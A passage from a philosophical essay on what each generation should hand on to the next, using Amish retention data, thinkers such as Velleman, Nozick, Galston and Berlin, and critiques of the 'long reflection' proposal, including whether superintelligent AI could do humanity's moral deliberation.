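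Being open about this lets the successors examine the reason and, if they reject it, clear the forest. But sincere ancestors can still be wrong. People in the nineteenth century could have handed on their gender roles in the same spirit, just as sure that they were passing on something good. How much harm such errors do depends on what the ancestors leave, because successors can ignore a forest more easily than they can escape a marriage law.

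John O'Neill, another environmental philosopher, claims that deciding what to pass on means arguing about the good life. If so, people who say they are only preserving opportunities are taking part in that argument without admitting it. We can test his claim by looking for a way to choose what to pass on that avoids the argument.

One candidate is money, which later people can spend according to their own values. Suppose the present generation has secured food, water and peace for its successors and has 40 units of money left over. It could spend them on guarding an old forest, or invest them at 2 percent a year and leave about 80 after 35 years. A successor who wants a hospital would rather have the 80, but one who wants the forest can't buy it if loggers have felled it in the meantime. Money can buy only what is still for sale, so leaving money favors people who want those things.

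Another approach is to pass on only things that everyone can use. Imagine that the people of the valley must leave before a flood and can store 1,000 books in a vault for whoever comes later. They might fill it with dictionaries, medical handbooks and farming manuals. Readers of every faith could use these, but they would find no scriptures, novels or songs. A believer might gladly trade half the manuals for one copy of her holy book.

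They could also draw lots. Nobody could then favor a book at the last moment, but someone would first have to decide which tickets go into the hat. If forty commentaries on one scripture get forty tickets and a small religion's only book gets one, the draw strongly favors the larger religion. Giving each religion one ticket avoids this, but then someone has to decide whether two sects are one religion or two.

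O'Neill's claim still seems too strong if he means it to cover every bequest. People can decide not to poison the drinking water without comparing ways of life, because herders and city people can agree that they both need to drink. They may argue about who should pay, but that is a question of fairness between people.

The people filling the vault only have to think that reasonable people might want to live by the scriptures they store. That is a much weaker judgment than thinking that the scriptures are true or that their followers live well, and it is all Clark needs for her forest. A generation could make the same judgment about a great many ways of life, including some it finds tedious.

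But the vault has only 1,000 places. Once those run out, the people filling it have to decide whose book matters more, and they can't settle that by calling both reasonable. A generation with 40 units to spend faces the same kind of choice if it can save the old forest or the last speakers' language but not both.

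## Ways of life that depend on options being closed

Some ways of life depend on certain choices being unavailable. Adding an option can damage them, even though nobody is worse off because the vault contains a book they will never read. A monk may take a permanent vow so that he can stop asking every spring whether to stay. The woman who holds the valley sacred wants building there to be forbidden, not merely something nobody has yet voted for. Suppose that in each of twelve generations, the eldest child of one family has tended a shrine in the valley. The family considers this a duty they are born with, and would find it odd to ask a child whether she wanted it.

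Critics can use such cases to argue that keeping options open favors liberal and pluralist futures:

1. Some goods consist partly in a choice being off the table.
2. A policy that keeps every exit available weakens those goods.
3. Ways of life built around them therefore shrink under the policy.
4. So the policy tilts the future toward people who don't need such goods.

Since no policy can have neutral effects, the conclusion matters only if the tilt is large or if another policy would avoid it.

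A lot also depends on what "off the table" means. The monk can walk out of the gate, so leaving is still an option for him, even if his brothers would never speak to him again. A generation that just refuses to foreclose options has no reason to oppose monasteries. It would threaten them only if it also insisted that leaving be easy and respectable. The woman's position is harder to accommodate, because she wants a law that later people can't repeal, and anyone who wants to avoid lock-in has to refuse her.

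### How an unused option can do harm

Having an extra option can make a person worse off. In his essay "Is More Choice Better Than Less?", Gerald Dworkin challenged the assumption that an extra option is harmless because people who don't want it can ignore it, according to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a note for a philosophy course. The philosopher David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, builds on Dworkin's examples and on earlier ones by the economist Thomas Schelling. A night cashier is safer if he can't open the safe, since robbers then have no reason to threaten him. A union leader whose members won't let him accept a pay cut can often get a better deal than one who is free to concede.

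Those options do harm by exposing people to pressure, but an option can also do harm without pressure, as a dinner invitation can. If nobody invites you, you miss the dinner by default. Once you are invited, you can miss it only by refusing, and refusing may be worse than going, even if you would have been happiest not being asked.

Velleman uses this point to oppose giving patients a right to choose euthanasia, though he thinks it is right to help some patients die. He assumes for the sake of argument that patients never choose wrongly. Once a patient is allowed to choose death, he argues, other people will see her survival as her choice and may expect her to justify it. If she doubts that she can justify it to her tired family, she may correctly judge that dying is now the better choice, and still be worse off than if she had never been given the option.

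The shrine keepers could suffer something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose that keeping the shrine is worth 10 to them while nobody is allowed to sell the land. Once a buyer can make an offer, they have to explain to their poorer cousins why they turned the money down, and keeping the shrine is worth only 6. Selling is worth 7. Then

value of {keep} = 10

value of {keep, sell} = max(6, 7) = 7.

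They would be right to sell, but also right to wish that selling had never become possible. The earlier formula for valuing option sets did not capture this because it gave each option a fixed value, regardless of which other options were available.

Velleman adds that we can't always solve the problem by asking people whether they want the option, because the question may do the same harm as the offer. He also denies that his argument is paternalistic. A generation that closed an option for his reason would be acting to avoid harming its successors, not because it doubted their judgment.

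But the harm he describes comes largely from other people knowing about the option and expecting an explanation. Nobody expects a monk to explain why he didn't become an astronaut, for example, so having that option does him little harm of this kind. Some defenders of assisted dying also argue that the option can comfort people who never use it. In the same way, a monk may pray more easily because he knows he is free to leave. So the first two steps of the critics' argument hold only for some options and some people.

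Liberal societies also depend on closed options, though liberals and traditionalists disagree about which options should be closed. Velleman compares the right to die with a right to duel in a culture obsessed with honor, where men would have to fight because they could no longer decline without disgrace. The secret ballot protects voters by making it hard for them to prove how they voted, so nobody can reliably buy or extort their votes.

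### Attachment to particular things

The shrine keepers' reluctance to sell also resembles an attitude that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler defended in lectures at Oxford in 2015, which drew on drafts of his book *Why Worry about Future Generations?* Scheffler holds that valuing something involves being attached to it as well as believing it is valuable. Someone who values her family's antique rug has reasons to look after it that don't apply to an equally fine rug in a shop. People can form such attachments only to things that exist or have existed, so they favor existing things over possible ones, and he sees nothing irrational in this.

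Scheffler develops the philosopher G. A. Cohen's idea that we should regret the destruction of a valuable thing even when something better replaces it. Cohen compared adding something worth 5 without destroying anything with adding something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. People who only want to maximize value are indifferent, but a conservative in Cohen's sense prefers the first option. By this standard, a calculation that weighs a forest worth 100 against a city worth 40 is incomplete, because it treats the forest as an amount of value that a large enough gain could replace.

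This helps explain why some people don't want the valley to be permanently up for decision. But Scheffler's view doesn't fully support the critics' case, because he accepts that other reasons can outweigh attachment and thinks that caring about humanity's future includes wanting its unpredictable creativity to continue. In a review of his book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves objected that he mainly shows that future generations already matter to us, when the usual aim is to show that they should. Similarly, the shrine keepers' love for the shrine gives them a reason to hand it on, but it doesn't show that their great-grandchildren must love it too.

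### Binding oneself and binding one's children

Defenders of openness can reply that many people in open societies bind themselves by marrying, enlisting or taking vows. The law may refuse to enforce a vow, but it doesn't stop anyone from keeping one. Some of these commitments even require the option to leave. If a monk couldn't leave his monastery, staying would no longer show that he was faithful.

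Two people who want a marriage that neither can end can't have one in a country that grants divorce on request. They can promise never to ask for a divorce, but each then has to rely on the other's character. Still, people who want strict commitments can come fairly close to having them.

An inherited duty is different, because the eldest daughter of the shrine keepers never promised anything. If she may decline without penalty, the duty becomes a job that the family offers to its eldest child first. The critics are right that openness destroys something here. Even if she accepts, the family has lost what it valued, just as someone who has been invited can no longer be absent by default.

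A defender could answer that parents have no claim to a good that consists in someone else's lack of choice. This is plausible, and the daughter may want to be a surgeon. But her parents would say that she already owes the duty, as she owes care to a sick brother, so nobody is taking anything from her. Anyone who overrules them assumes that people have only the special duties they accept, which is incompatible with many conceptions of the good.

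### How the Amish have fared

If the third step is right, communities that restrict their members' choices should dwindle wherever members are allowed to leave. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, are a useful test case. They restrict technology, dress plainly and try to live apart from the wider world. Most children leave school after eighth grade. At 16, young people get a chance to experience the outside world before deciding whether to be baptized.

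The Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies' *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population at 421,200 in June 2026, up 32 percent since 2017. It doubles about every 20 years. On average, at least 85 percent of Amish children join the church as young adults.

Researchers can't measure this with ordinary surveys. Colyer, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reviving the Demographic Study of the Amish*, recall a sociologist who sent questionnaires to 40 Amish people in 1954 and got none back. Demographers rely instead on directories that Amish communities print for their own use. A typical entry lists a couple's children, with a code for each child's status in the church. In an interview with Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson describes data of this kind on more than 263,000 people, roughly 90 percent of the Amish. About 85 percent of those born Amish had stayed.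 (The Young Center's population total also draws on an almanac, newspaper correspondents and local informants.)

The figures are approximate. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, used the 1993 directory for the Geauga settlement in Ohio, which covered 3,768 adult children, and classed 8.3 percent of them as no longer Amish. That share may be too high, because the parents of 29 percent of that group had given no status for them, and some may have been Amish elsewhere. The count could also miss some people who left, since a couple who left with their children would presumably not be in a directory of Amish households.

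Such data also miss many of the stricter groups, as Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) note in *Amish fertility in the United States*. Those groups may well keep a different share of their children. According to *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, in 2005 the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish in Ohio kept 97 percent of their children, the Old Order 86 percent, and the less conservative New Order 60 percent.

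High retention does not explain the growth by itself. If we ignore converts and early deaths,

members in the next generation per member now = (children per woman ÷ 2) × share who stay.

Anderson found 6.1 children per woman. If 85% of children stay, each generation is about 2.6 times the size of the last (3.05 × 0.85), which matches a population that doubles every 20 years if a generation is about 27 years. With the same retention but the 1.5 children per woman that he gives as the national average, the community would shrink by more than a third each generation, to about 0.64 times its size (0.75 × 0.85).

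Converts would not make up the loss. Anderson and a colleague found only 154 over the past 70 or 80 years. *Study*, an article on the website Amish America, reports that many of them later left.

So the third step is false as a general claim, though a way of life with fewer children might well shrink as the critics predict. Researchers study the Amish partly because the Amish have lasted, so a fair test would also include communities that dissolved and left no directories.

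The trend in Geauga is harder for the critics to explain. About 30 percent of people born there between 1928 and 1937 left the church, compared with about 5 percent of those born between 1958 and 1967. Over roughly the same period, the Amish came into closer contact with outsiders. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31 to 17 percent, while more men worked in factories, lumber yards and construction. Greksa and Korbin suggest that young people who know the outside world better may be better able to judge its drawbacks. They also suggest that Amish and non-Amish ways of life have grown further apart, which may make Amish identity clearer.

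Another possible explanation is that people lose a lot by leaving. Those who leave before baptism lose some contact with their families and communities. Those who leave afterward face excommunication and shunning, although Stone and colleagues say the practice varies widely among Amish groups. In Ohio, stricter groups keep more of their children, which fits either explanation. Strict communities may inspire more loyalty, or they may make their members less able to live elsewhere.

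In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents keep their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, thought courts should ask the children what they wanted. *Making Sect Life Better* (Wang 2009) uses census data to compare speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the Amish language, born before 1958 with those born later, whom the exemption covered. Schooling fell by about 10 to 13 months, and hourly wages fell by about 20 to 34 percent.

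Surprisingly, Wang also finds that more young people left, and attributes an attrition rate of 7 to 9 percent to the ban on high school. He argues that religious life is better for each member when the others put more time into it. People who could earn a lot outside put in less, and the ban makes them choose between schooling and the church. When the state forced everyone to attend high school, such people could have both, so the church had more members but they were less committed. If he is right, open options can weaken a community without reducing its numbers.

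In Geauga, however, the first people to grow up under the exemption left less often than those born in the decade before. This may be partly because Ohio had allowed a vocational program instead of ordinary high school since 1958, so the ruling changed less there.

The Amish have an advantage that other traditional groups lack. If 15 percent of their children leave, the other 85 percent can go on living as before, whereas the woman who holds the valley sacred may lose everything even if only 15 percent of its people are free to build there. The Amish have also survived by relaxing some of their rules, such as the one that made factory work grounds for excommunication. People who hold land sacred can't gradually compromise on its sacredness in the same way.

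### A world of many communities

If some closed communities can survive in an open society, perhaps a whole world could make room for every way of life. Nozick attempts this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a framework of many utopian communities, in which people are free to leave and no community may conquer another. He allows communities to be as strict as they like, and their members to give up liberties that the framework itself could not take from them.

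Nozick thought that people who want their favored kind of community to exist can support his framework wholeheartedly, as can missionaries who want everyone to join but will only use persuasion. Those who want to force everyone into a single pattern will oppose it, and he saw no way to satisfy people who are unhappy unless others live as they prescribe.

Illiberal societies can also have reason to exclude conquerors. Two theocracies could sign a treaty not to invade each other, each to protect its own faith. Free exit is harder to justify to them, because a theocracy may regard a citizen who leaves as a soul it has failed to save. The treaty would give each faith a secure home, while Nozick's framework gives that security only to faiths that can keep their members without forcing them to stay.

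Nozick's rule about exit is less strict for adults than it sounds, since he believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. A founding generation could therefore give up its own right to leave, but not its children's. Nozick admitted that children raise difficult problems, and he thought they must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, even though their community may think it important that they don't. The shrine keepers could therefore keep their shrine, but they couldn't be certain that none of their children would ever consider another life.

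MacAskill compares Nozick's proposal with the writer Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" and with his own "morally exploratory world" from *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The core idea of his version is that individuals' free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time. This is a more ambitious aim than that of Nozick's framework, because the arrangement is supposed to identify the best societies as well as make room for different ones.

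The Amish show how hard it would be to tell which societies are winning, because the answer depends on whether winning means attracting people or growing. Almost nobody joins the Amish and about 15 percent of their children leave, yet at their present growth rate they would number more than 400 million in 200 years. That growth would come from births, and hardly anyone would take it as proof that theirs is the best way to live.

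Migration is also an unfair test of some goods. An outsider can move to a rich city and enjoy its theaters within a week, but she can't become the thirteenth generation to tend the shrine by moving to the valley. Judging ways of life by how many migrants they attract would therefore undervalue the shrine, even if life around it were excellent.

MacAskill recognized in the book that his world would have to lock in certain institutions, such as fairly free migration, to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. That may be a good trade-off, but it leaves communities that reject free movement with no hope of changing the rules by argument.

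### Autonomy, diversity and value pluralism

Both frameworks combine two aims that the political theorist William Galston separated in "Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995). One is autonomy, the ability to examine one's own way of life and choose another. The other is diversity, the survival of groups that live in different ways, including groups that discourage such examination. Galston argued that promoting autonomy can endanger diversity, though liberals often assume it protects it, because it puts pressure on every group that does not prize autonomy. He thought liberals should give priority to diversity.

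His distinction shows that the advice to keep options open is ambiguous. An extra year of school leaves an Amish child with more options, but if enough such requirements wore the community down, later people would lose the option of growing up Amish. Someone who wants to keep options open for each child will want to require the extra year, while someone who wants to keep open the range of lives that humanity can lead may prefer to exempt the Amish.

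Galston insisted that members of a group have a meaningful right to leave, which requires that they know about other ways of life, can assess them, are free of brainwashing, and have what they need to live elsewhere. The Amish meet some of these conditions easily, since many of them work alongside outsiders. The last condition is more doubtful for a 20-year-old with eight years of schooling, although one who has worked in construction has a marketable skill. The more seriously we take these conditions, the more we have to promote the autonomy that Galston did not want to impose.

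A more radical challenge starts from value pluralism, the claim that values themselves are plural and that nobody can realize all of them in a single life. Berger (2015), in *Genuine Value Pluralism and the Foundations of Liberalism*, distinguishes this from political pluralism, which begins with the fact that people disagree about what is good. For a value pluralist, the monk's steadiness and the explorer's daring can both be real goods, even if everyone agrees that only one is admirable.

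Isaiah Berlin, the best-known value pluralist, thought this supported liberalism. In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), he argued that because ultimate values conflict, people can't avoid choosing between them, and this is why they value the freedom to choose. The philosopher John Gray replied in *Isaiah Berlin* (1995) that the conclusion doesn't follow. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. There are many genuine goods, and some conflicts between them have no single right resolution.
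2. Some of these goods can flourish only in societies that restrict choice.
3. The freedom to choose is itself only one good among others.
4. Reason therefore doesn't require a society built around such goods to give them up for more freedom.

Gray seems right about the logic. People must sometimes choose between goods, but it doesn't follow that they should have as many choices as possible, or that choosing matters more than loyalty or holiness. Berlin later told an interviewer that he believed in both pluralism and liberalism but did not think they were logically connected.

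Liberals can still argue that a pluralist should prefer open societies because each contains more kinds of good than a closed one. But a world with both kinds of society may contain more kinds of good than a world with only open ones. Suppose there are ten goods, and an open society can support eight of them, while a closed society can support only three, including the two that open societies can't. Ten open societies would then contain eight goods between them, while nine open societies and one closed society would contain all ten.

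Such a pluralist could favor leaving one valley closed forever, with its shrine and its inherited duties, while the rest of the world stayed open. But some of the children born there would want to leave. Letting them go might destroy the two goods that justified closing the valley, and keeping them there would deny them freedom for the sake of a variety that mostly improves how other people see the world. If Gray is right that some conflicts between goods have no single right resolution, value pluralism may not settle whether those goods are worth the children's freedom.

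## Letting later people decide by reflection

If nobody today can say whether a shrine's inherited duties are worth the freedom lost by the children born to them, one response is to leave the question to people who have had longer to think. The long reflection would do this for humanity's largest choices. In an interview recorded in February 2026 with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, MacAskill compares this approach to the American Constitutional Convention, which locked in a process of deliberation rather than an outcome and left room for experiments.

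A process still requires choices about its design, and each can help some values more than others. Suppose the present generation sets up an inquiry into what the valley is for, and nobody may build there or turn the forest into a permanent reserve until the inquiry reports. The founders have to decide who sits on the inquiry, which arguments it should heed and when it must stop.

### Who takes part

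In 2018, MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people taking part. He gives Wiblin a reason for spreading power widely that doesn't depend on a belief in equal rights. He thinks someone with total power would probably reflect badly, because people tend to examine their values when they have to deal with one another. Equal membership still goes against the views of both the theocrat and the shrine keepers. A theocrat could accept MacAskill's point about psychology and still want priests to have the last word. The shrine keepers might say that a family that has tended the place for twelve generations knows something about it that a newcomer with a vote does not.

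Letting later people decide by reflection also favors those who can speak for themselves. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, where MacAskill works, traces much past moral progress to groups that protested and went on strike on their own behalf. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do this, so how well they fare depends on how many participants happen to care about them.

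Birth rates matter too if everyone has an equal say. If herders are 1 percent of the participants at the start, and their numbers grow 0.1 percent a year faster than everyone else's, they will still be under 3 percent after 1,000 years. After 10,000 years, the length MacAskill had in mind, they will be over 99 percent, even if they have persuaded nobody. The founders could prevent this by regulating births, or by giving votes to ways of life instead of people, but either rule would favor some other group.

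### What people must not do in the meantime

MacAskill wanted people to hold off on settling other stars and on committing permanently to one set of values. Waiting is easier for someone who doubts that she knows what is best than for someone who thinks it urgent to fill the galaxy with happy people, or someone who wants a forest protected forever.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), suspect that the restrictions would have to go much further. Economic growth changes societies radically, and at 3 percent a year, output would be more than 360 times larger in 200 years. They argue that to spend a 200-year reflection preparing for such a change, people would first have to block it. That would mean blocking even modest growth, since output would still grow about sevenfold at 1 percent a year. So a proposal that sounds liberal might be illiberal in practice. While the reflection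 lasted, the ascetics and the supporters of degrowth would also get much of what they want to make permanent.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related criticism in 2021, which the forum post *robin hanson on the long reflection* quotes at length. He argues that many small local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries, he argues, would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. He thinks such coordination should be called "world government".

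Ord calls the target of this criticism a straw man. He was replying to Dai (2026), who proposes in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that humanity slowly repair its failings before it builds extremely powerful technologies. Ord says that neither he nor MacAskill suggested banning all new technology. On his account, people would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until they were sure the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. Meanwhile they would keep making narrower tools, for which he mentions Wikipedia and theorem provers as models.

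This answers the charge that somebody would have to police everyday life. But it doesn't answer Hanson's point about accumulation, because Ord would ideally like the reflection to last thousands of years. Output that grows by 1 percent a year is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 years. To keep the increase below tenfold over 3,000 years, people would have to hold growth under 0.08 percent a year. In the valley, the inquiry might forbid a city but allow a road and a school. A century later, the herders' grandchildren might all have taken jobs elsewhere, leaving no herders by the time the inquiry considers herding. Ways of life that survive ordinary change would then have gained an advantage over those that don't, even though nobody took a radical step.

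People also disagree about which steps are radical. A commenter on the post about Hanson imagines that scientists learn to stop aging within 100 years. This might change society irreversibly, but the commenter doubts that people would accept a ban on living past 120 while others spent thousands of years working out whether an ageless society was desirable.

Goldstein and Salib consider another interpretation, on which liberal societies have been engaged in the long reflection for centuries, since markets and elections keep leading people to revise their views of what is valuable. In that case, the two say they can't tell what new processes the proposal would add. Ord comes close to this interpretation when he describes the long reflection as continuing a messy process, thousands of years old, that includes philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. But he also wants irreversible actions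 delayed. That would be new, since a single country or company could now begin one without waiting for anyone else to finish thinking.

### Whether a static world would think well

A halt to physical progress might also make people worse at moral inquiry. People who trade or build bridges find out when they are wrong, and the careful habits they acquire may carry over to ethics. If the economy stops growing, one person can get richer only if somebody else gets poorer, so people have more reason to use moral arguments to win a larger share, and conclusions that suit the speaker would gain acceptance.

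Safety could also change people's values. Some people become committed altruists because they grow up among urgent problems, and fewer may do so if earlier generations have already dealt with famine and war. Later people's values wouldn't necessarily be worse, but they would depend partly on conditions that earlier generations chose.

The historical evidence for this objection is mixed. Confucius and Aristotle lived in economies that hardly grew, and people still study them. Ord is encouraged by the moral progress of the last 3,000 years, though for much of that time very few people were free to think about moral questions. But those societies weren't sheltered as a long reflection would be, and nobody knows whether their philosophers would have done better or worse without wars and bad harvests. The objection is strongest against a reflection that stops growth altogether, and Ord doesn't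 want that kind.

### Which arguments are better

MacAskill wants people to be able and motivated to reflect on their values, and he wants better arguments to win out. Dai objects that people disagree about which arguments are better. He also thinks that most people lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition they would need to reflect well, and he expects AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. To solve these problems, someone would have to discover the right way to deliberate about values and explain it so convincingly that everyone agreed, which nobody has done. Dai adds that morality is largely a contest for status, and that people rarely discuss this because admitting it would lower their own status.

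The people of the valley would face this difficulty as soon as they began their inquiry. The planner thinks an argument is better if it explains more with fewer assumptions. The herder trusts whichever view people have lived by and lived well. The woman who holds the valley sacred judges an argument by whether it agrees with what the god has revealed. All three might promise to abide by the best argument, but each would use a different standard to decide which one is best. They can't leave the choice of standard to further reflection, because they would need a standard to tell whether that reflection had gone well.

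If there are no objective moral facts, small differences in method could matter a great deal. Forethought says each person would have to settle several things by preference, including how much weight to give first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to let reflection move her from her starting views. It compares people who agree now to walkers who have each gone 10 meters from the same spot. They are still close together but may not be after 100 miles. Two walkers whose directions differ by 5 degrees are less than a meter apart after 10 meters and almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that the order in which people learn things may matter, since what they read first affects how they understand the rest.

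Defenders can reply that this assumes there are no moral facts. If there are, people whose reflection starts in different directions may still reach the same conclusions. In one of the 2018 interviews that MichaelA excerpted, MacAskill said he hopes that, if some moral view is correct, very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter.

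That test is unreliable because people converge under pressure as well as through argument. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining practice until 1890. That year, after intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Someone who compared only their earlier and later beliefs might conclude that they changed their minds because of a better argument.

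As another precaution, MacAskill would avoid committing to any one method of finding moral truth. Ord doesn't want any formal structure, because it might increase the risk of getting stuck. He also says he isn't sure how to make clear sense of the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. Dai hopes that humanity can continue the progress it has made so far, for reasons he calls mysterious. But both men are judging the past by values that the past produced. As Forethought remarks, it is trivially true that history has moved toward modern values.

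Without an agreed method, nobody can check whether the winning arguments are better or just spread more easily. Dai's objection seems right, but it applies just as much to a parliament that votes on the valley next week, and a parliament in a hurry would have less chance to notice its mistakes.

### People who already have an answer

Some people think the central moral questions are already settled. A religious believer may hold that revelation or a long tradition has answered them, and that a thousand years of inquiry would only delay doing what people already know they should do.

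For others, loyalty doesn't depend on arguments. In an example from Forethought, you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify favoring your partner over anyone else. Few people would decide against buying the present for that reason. The shrine keepers feel much the same about the shrine, and if they are asked for their reasons during the inquiry, they may already feel misunderstood.

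One reply is that such people can argue their case like anyone else. Ord lists religion among the sources of moral improvement, and theologians have argued with one another for centuries. The woman would be free to try to convince the inquiry that the valley is holy. This seems fair by Patten's standard of neutral treatment, which concerns how a policy accommodates people, not how they fare afterward.

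But the reasons she is allowed to give also matter. If the inquiry's rules exclude scripture because not everyone accepts it, they should also exclude the planner's intuition that happiness is good, which he can't prove either. He might answer that other people can consult their own intuitions but have no access to her revelation, and she might reply that anyone can pray. The inquiry treats them alike up to this point if both can give their reasons and each participant can decide what to make of them.

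They may still have very different amounts to lose. Consider a philosopher who wants people to use the valley in whatever way turns out to be best. She gets what she wants whether the inquiry convinces her that this is a city or a forest. The woman gets what she wants only if the inquiry supports her view. The process therefore favors people whose deepest commitment is to accept whatever conclusion the best argument supports. It isn't biased against religion as such, because a utilitarian who is already certain that the valley should be a city is in the same position as the woman.

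There may not be many of them. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on what is good confusing, doubt that it would change their views, or see their more reflective selves as undesirably alien. Some might accept a narrower kind of reflection that can't depart from certain starting beliefs, such as a religion or environmentalism. Politicians use their advisers this way, to work out how to carry out a worldview rather than whether to give it up. The shrine keepers could likewise deliberate for a century about how best to tend the shrine without questioning whether to tend it.

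If the founders let every group reflect within its own limits, they would treat the keepers and the philosopher more equally, but they would have much less reason to expect the groups to agree in the end. If they insisted that everyone be motivated to question their own values, they would have to encourage the keepers' children in a habit the keepers consider disloyal.

Believers might also expect to lose because of how societies are changing. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which finds that values generally shift from "traditional" to "secular-rational" as societies industrialize and then move into knowledge work. This trend may not last, since it may have depended on which countries industrialized first or on economic conditions that advanced AI would remove. The Amish, meanwhile, are growing quickly without persuading many outsiders.

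A believer might even welcome the reflection if developers would otherwise build next year, because the forest stays standing during the inquiry. She has much less reason to welcome it if most voters already share her faith and would pass the permanent ban tomorrow. So the delay tends to help people with firm convictions when they have little political support, and to become more of a setback as their support grows.

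### When the reflection ends

The EA Forum's entry lists proposed lengths for this period of reflection, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the "thousands or millions of years" that Dai suggested in 2019. MacAskill, who mentioned a million years in 2018, defended long periods by comparing humanity to someone choosing a career. Tens of thousands of years for humanity, on this comparison, would be like a few minutes for that person. Ord calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future.

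These figures don't settle who may declare the reflection finished. Each possible rule helps different people:

| Rule for ending | Who gains |
|---|---|
| A date fixed in advance | People who can persuade others quickly |
| A simple majority | The largest group, which may be the one with the most children |
| Near-unanimity | People who like the reflection and don't want it to end |

Hanson worries about the last of these. He expects people would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If a small group could veto proposals to end it, it might continue forever. For example, if ending it takes 90 percent of the vote, and 15 percent of people have come to think a life of debate is best, the other 85 percent have to keep debating.

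MacAskill's conditions make this worry more pressing, because he also wants the arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Rules that stop a demagogue from ending the reflection early would also hinder a sincere majority that thinks it has gone on long enough. One commenter on the post about Hanson accepts the danger and says that even a permanent reflection would be better than some alternatives, such as AI destroying humanity. Another would prefer an unconstrained world of emulated human minds, the scenario in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, to an eternal reflection. The two commenters may agree about the odds and still rank the outcomes differently, so deciding to run this risk isn't neutral between them.

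Dai has the opposite fear, that people will stop reflecting too soon because they are overconfident. He therefore doubts that humanity can secure its future until it has largely corrected its flaws. Ord would still deal with the most urgent dangers first, and he expects any remaining traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

Perhaps nobody would have to announce an end to the reflection. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who thinks that reflection might continue far into the future and take up new, perhaps local, questions as they arise. This avoids the veto problem, but it gives up the promise that nobody will do anything irreversible until humanity has worked out what it wants, since people would have to decide about each valley as they came to it.

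### Leaving the thinking to AI

MacAskill's best answer to the complaints about length is in a footnote to his essay on viatopia, where he says that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might not need to last very long in calendar time. If it took one year, growth of 3 percent would hardly matter, the proportions of herders and city people would barely change, and nobody would have to restrain the world for centuries.

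But then machines have to do most of the thinking. Goldstein and Salib imagine a superintelligence that does the equivalent of millions of years of human reflection in an hour, and ask what happens if its verdicts differ greatly from people's beliefs. Society could force everyone to obey the verdicts, which would be illiberal. Or the AI could defend its proposals in public like anyone else, with no special power to carry them out. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether this would have much effect, because the AI might not convince people.

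Forethought gives a reason to share that doubt. An argument that would change someone's mind after millions of years of study may not do so in a few weeks, just as a visitor could not quickly explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Quick reflection therefore favors people already willing to defer to an AI or to the wiser version of themselves they might have become.

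In 2018, MacAskill proposed that AI systems supply the arguments and humans judge them. This imposes nothing on anyone, but it is hard to combine with a short reflection, since people would have to absorb the arguments at their own pace. In answering the objections, Ord instead imagined the reflection taking place before anyone built superintelligence, because humanity doesn't have to run the risk of building it. Defenders can propose a quick reflection that relies on superintelligence or a slow one that does without it, but they can't claim the advantages of both.

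Whoever designs the AI systems would also influence the result. Wiblin suggested to MacAskill that many people would be disturbed by an AI system that tried to improve them morally, especially if its programmers had very different philosophical commitments. MacAskill answered that AI systems should help users reflect on their values and consider other people, but should not go as far as promoting a particular moral view. The philosopher in the valley would probably welcome an assistant that asked whether she had considered the other side. But the shrine keepers' daughter might ask the same assistant how to prepare for the spring ceremony and be asked whether she really wants to spend her life there, and her parents would say that the assistant had taken a side.

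## Options that some values want closed for good

After a century-long inquiry into how to use the valley, people might recommend a city or a forest. They might also recommend a plantation worked by slaves, a prison where guards torture dissidents, or sheds holding a million caged hens. All of these are options, since later people will be able to create them if they choose.

Few people who want to keep the future's options open mean to include options such as slavery, but it is hard to say how they could close those options forever. Slavery takes only people and force, so nobody can make it impossible. A generation could ban it and make the ban extremely hard to repeal, but that is the kind of lock-in that defenders of openness oppose. A defender who accepts permanent bans has to choose what to ban, and her choice will reflect her values. She could avoid that choice by rejecting permanent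 bans, but her policy would then protect later people's freedom to commit atrocities.

In *A dilemma on longtermist planning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a longtermist worries that planning for the far future resembles colonialism, because later people have to live with plans they never agreed to. The writer thinks fair warning would not fix this, since Columbus's conquest would still have been wrong if he had told the native chiefs about smallpox and given them 200 years to prepare. The writer tentatively concludes that longtermists should put preserving later people's options ahead of improvements that depend on their own worldview. But this seems to rule out ever settling how the world should be, and the writer feels sure that humanity should lock out some things for good, such as tuberculosis and battery farming.

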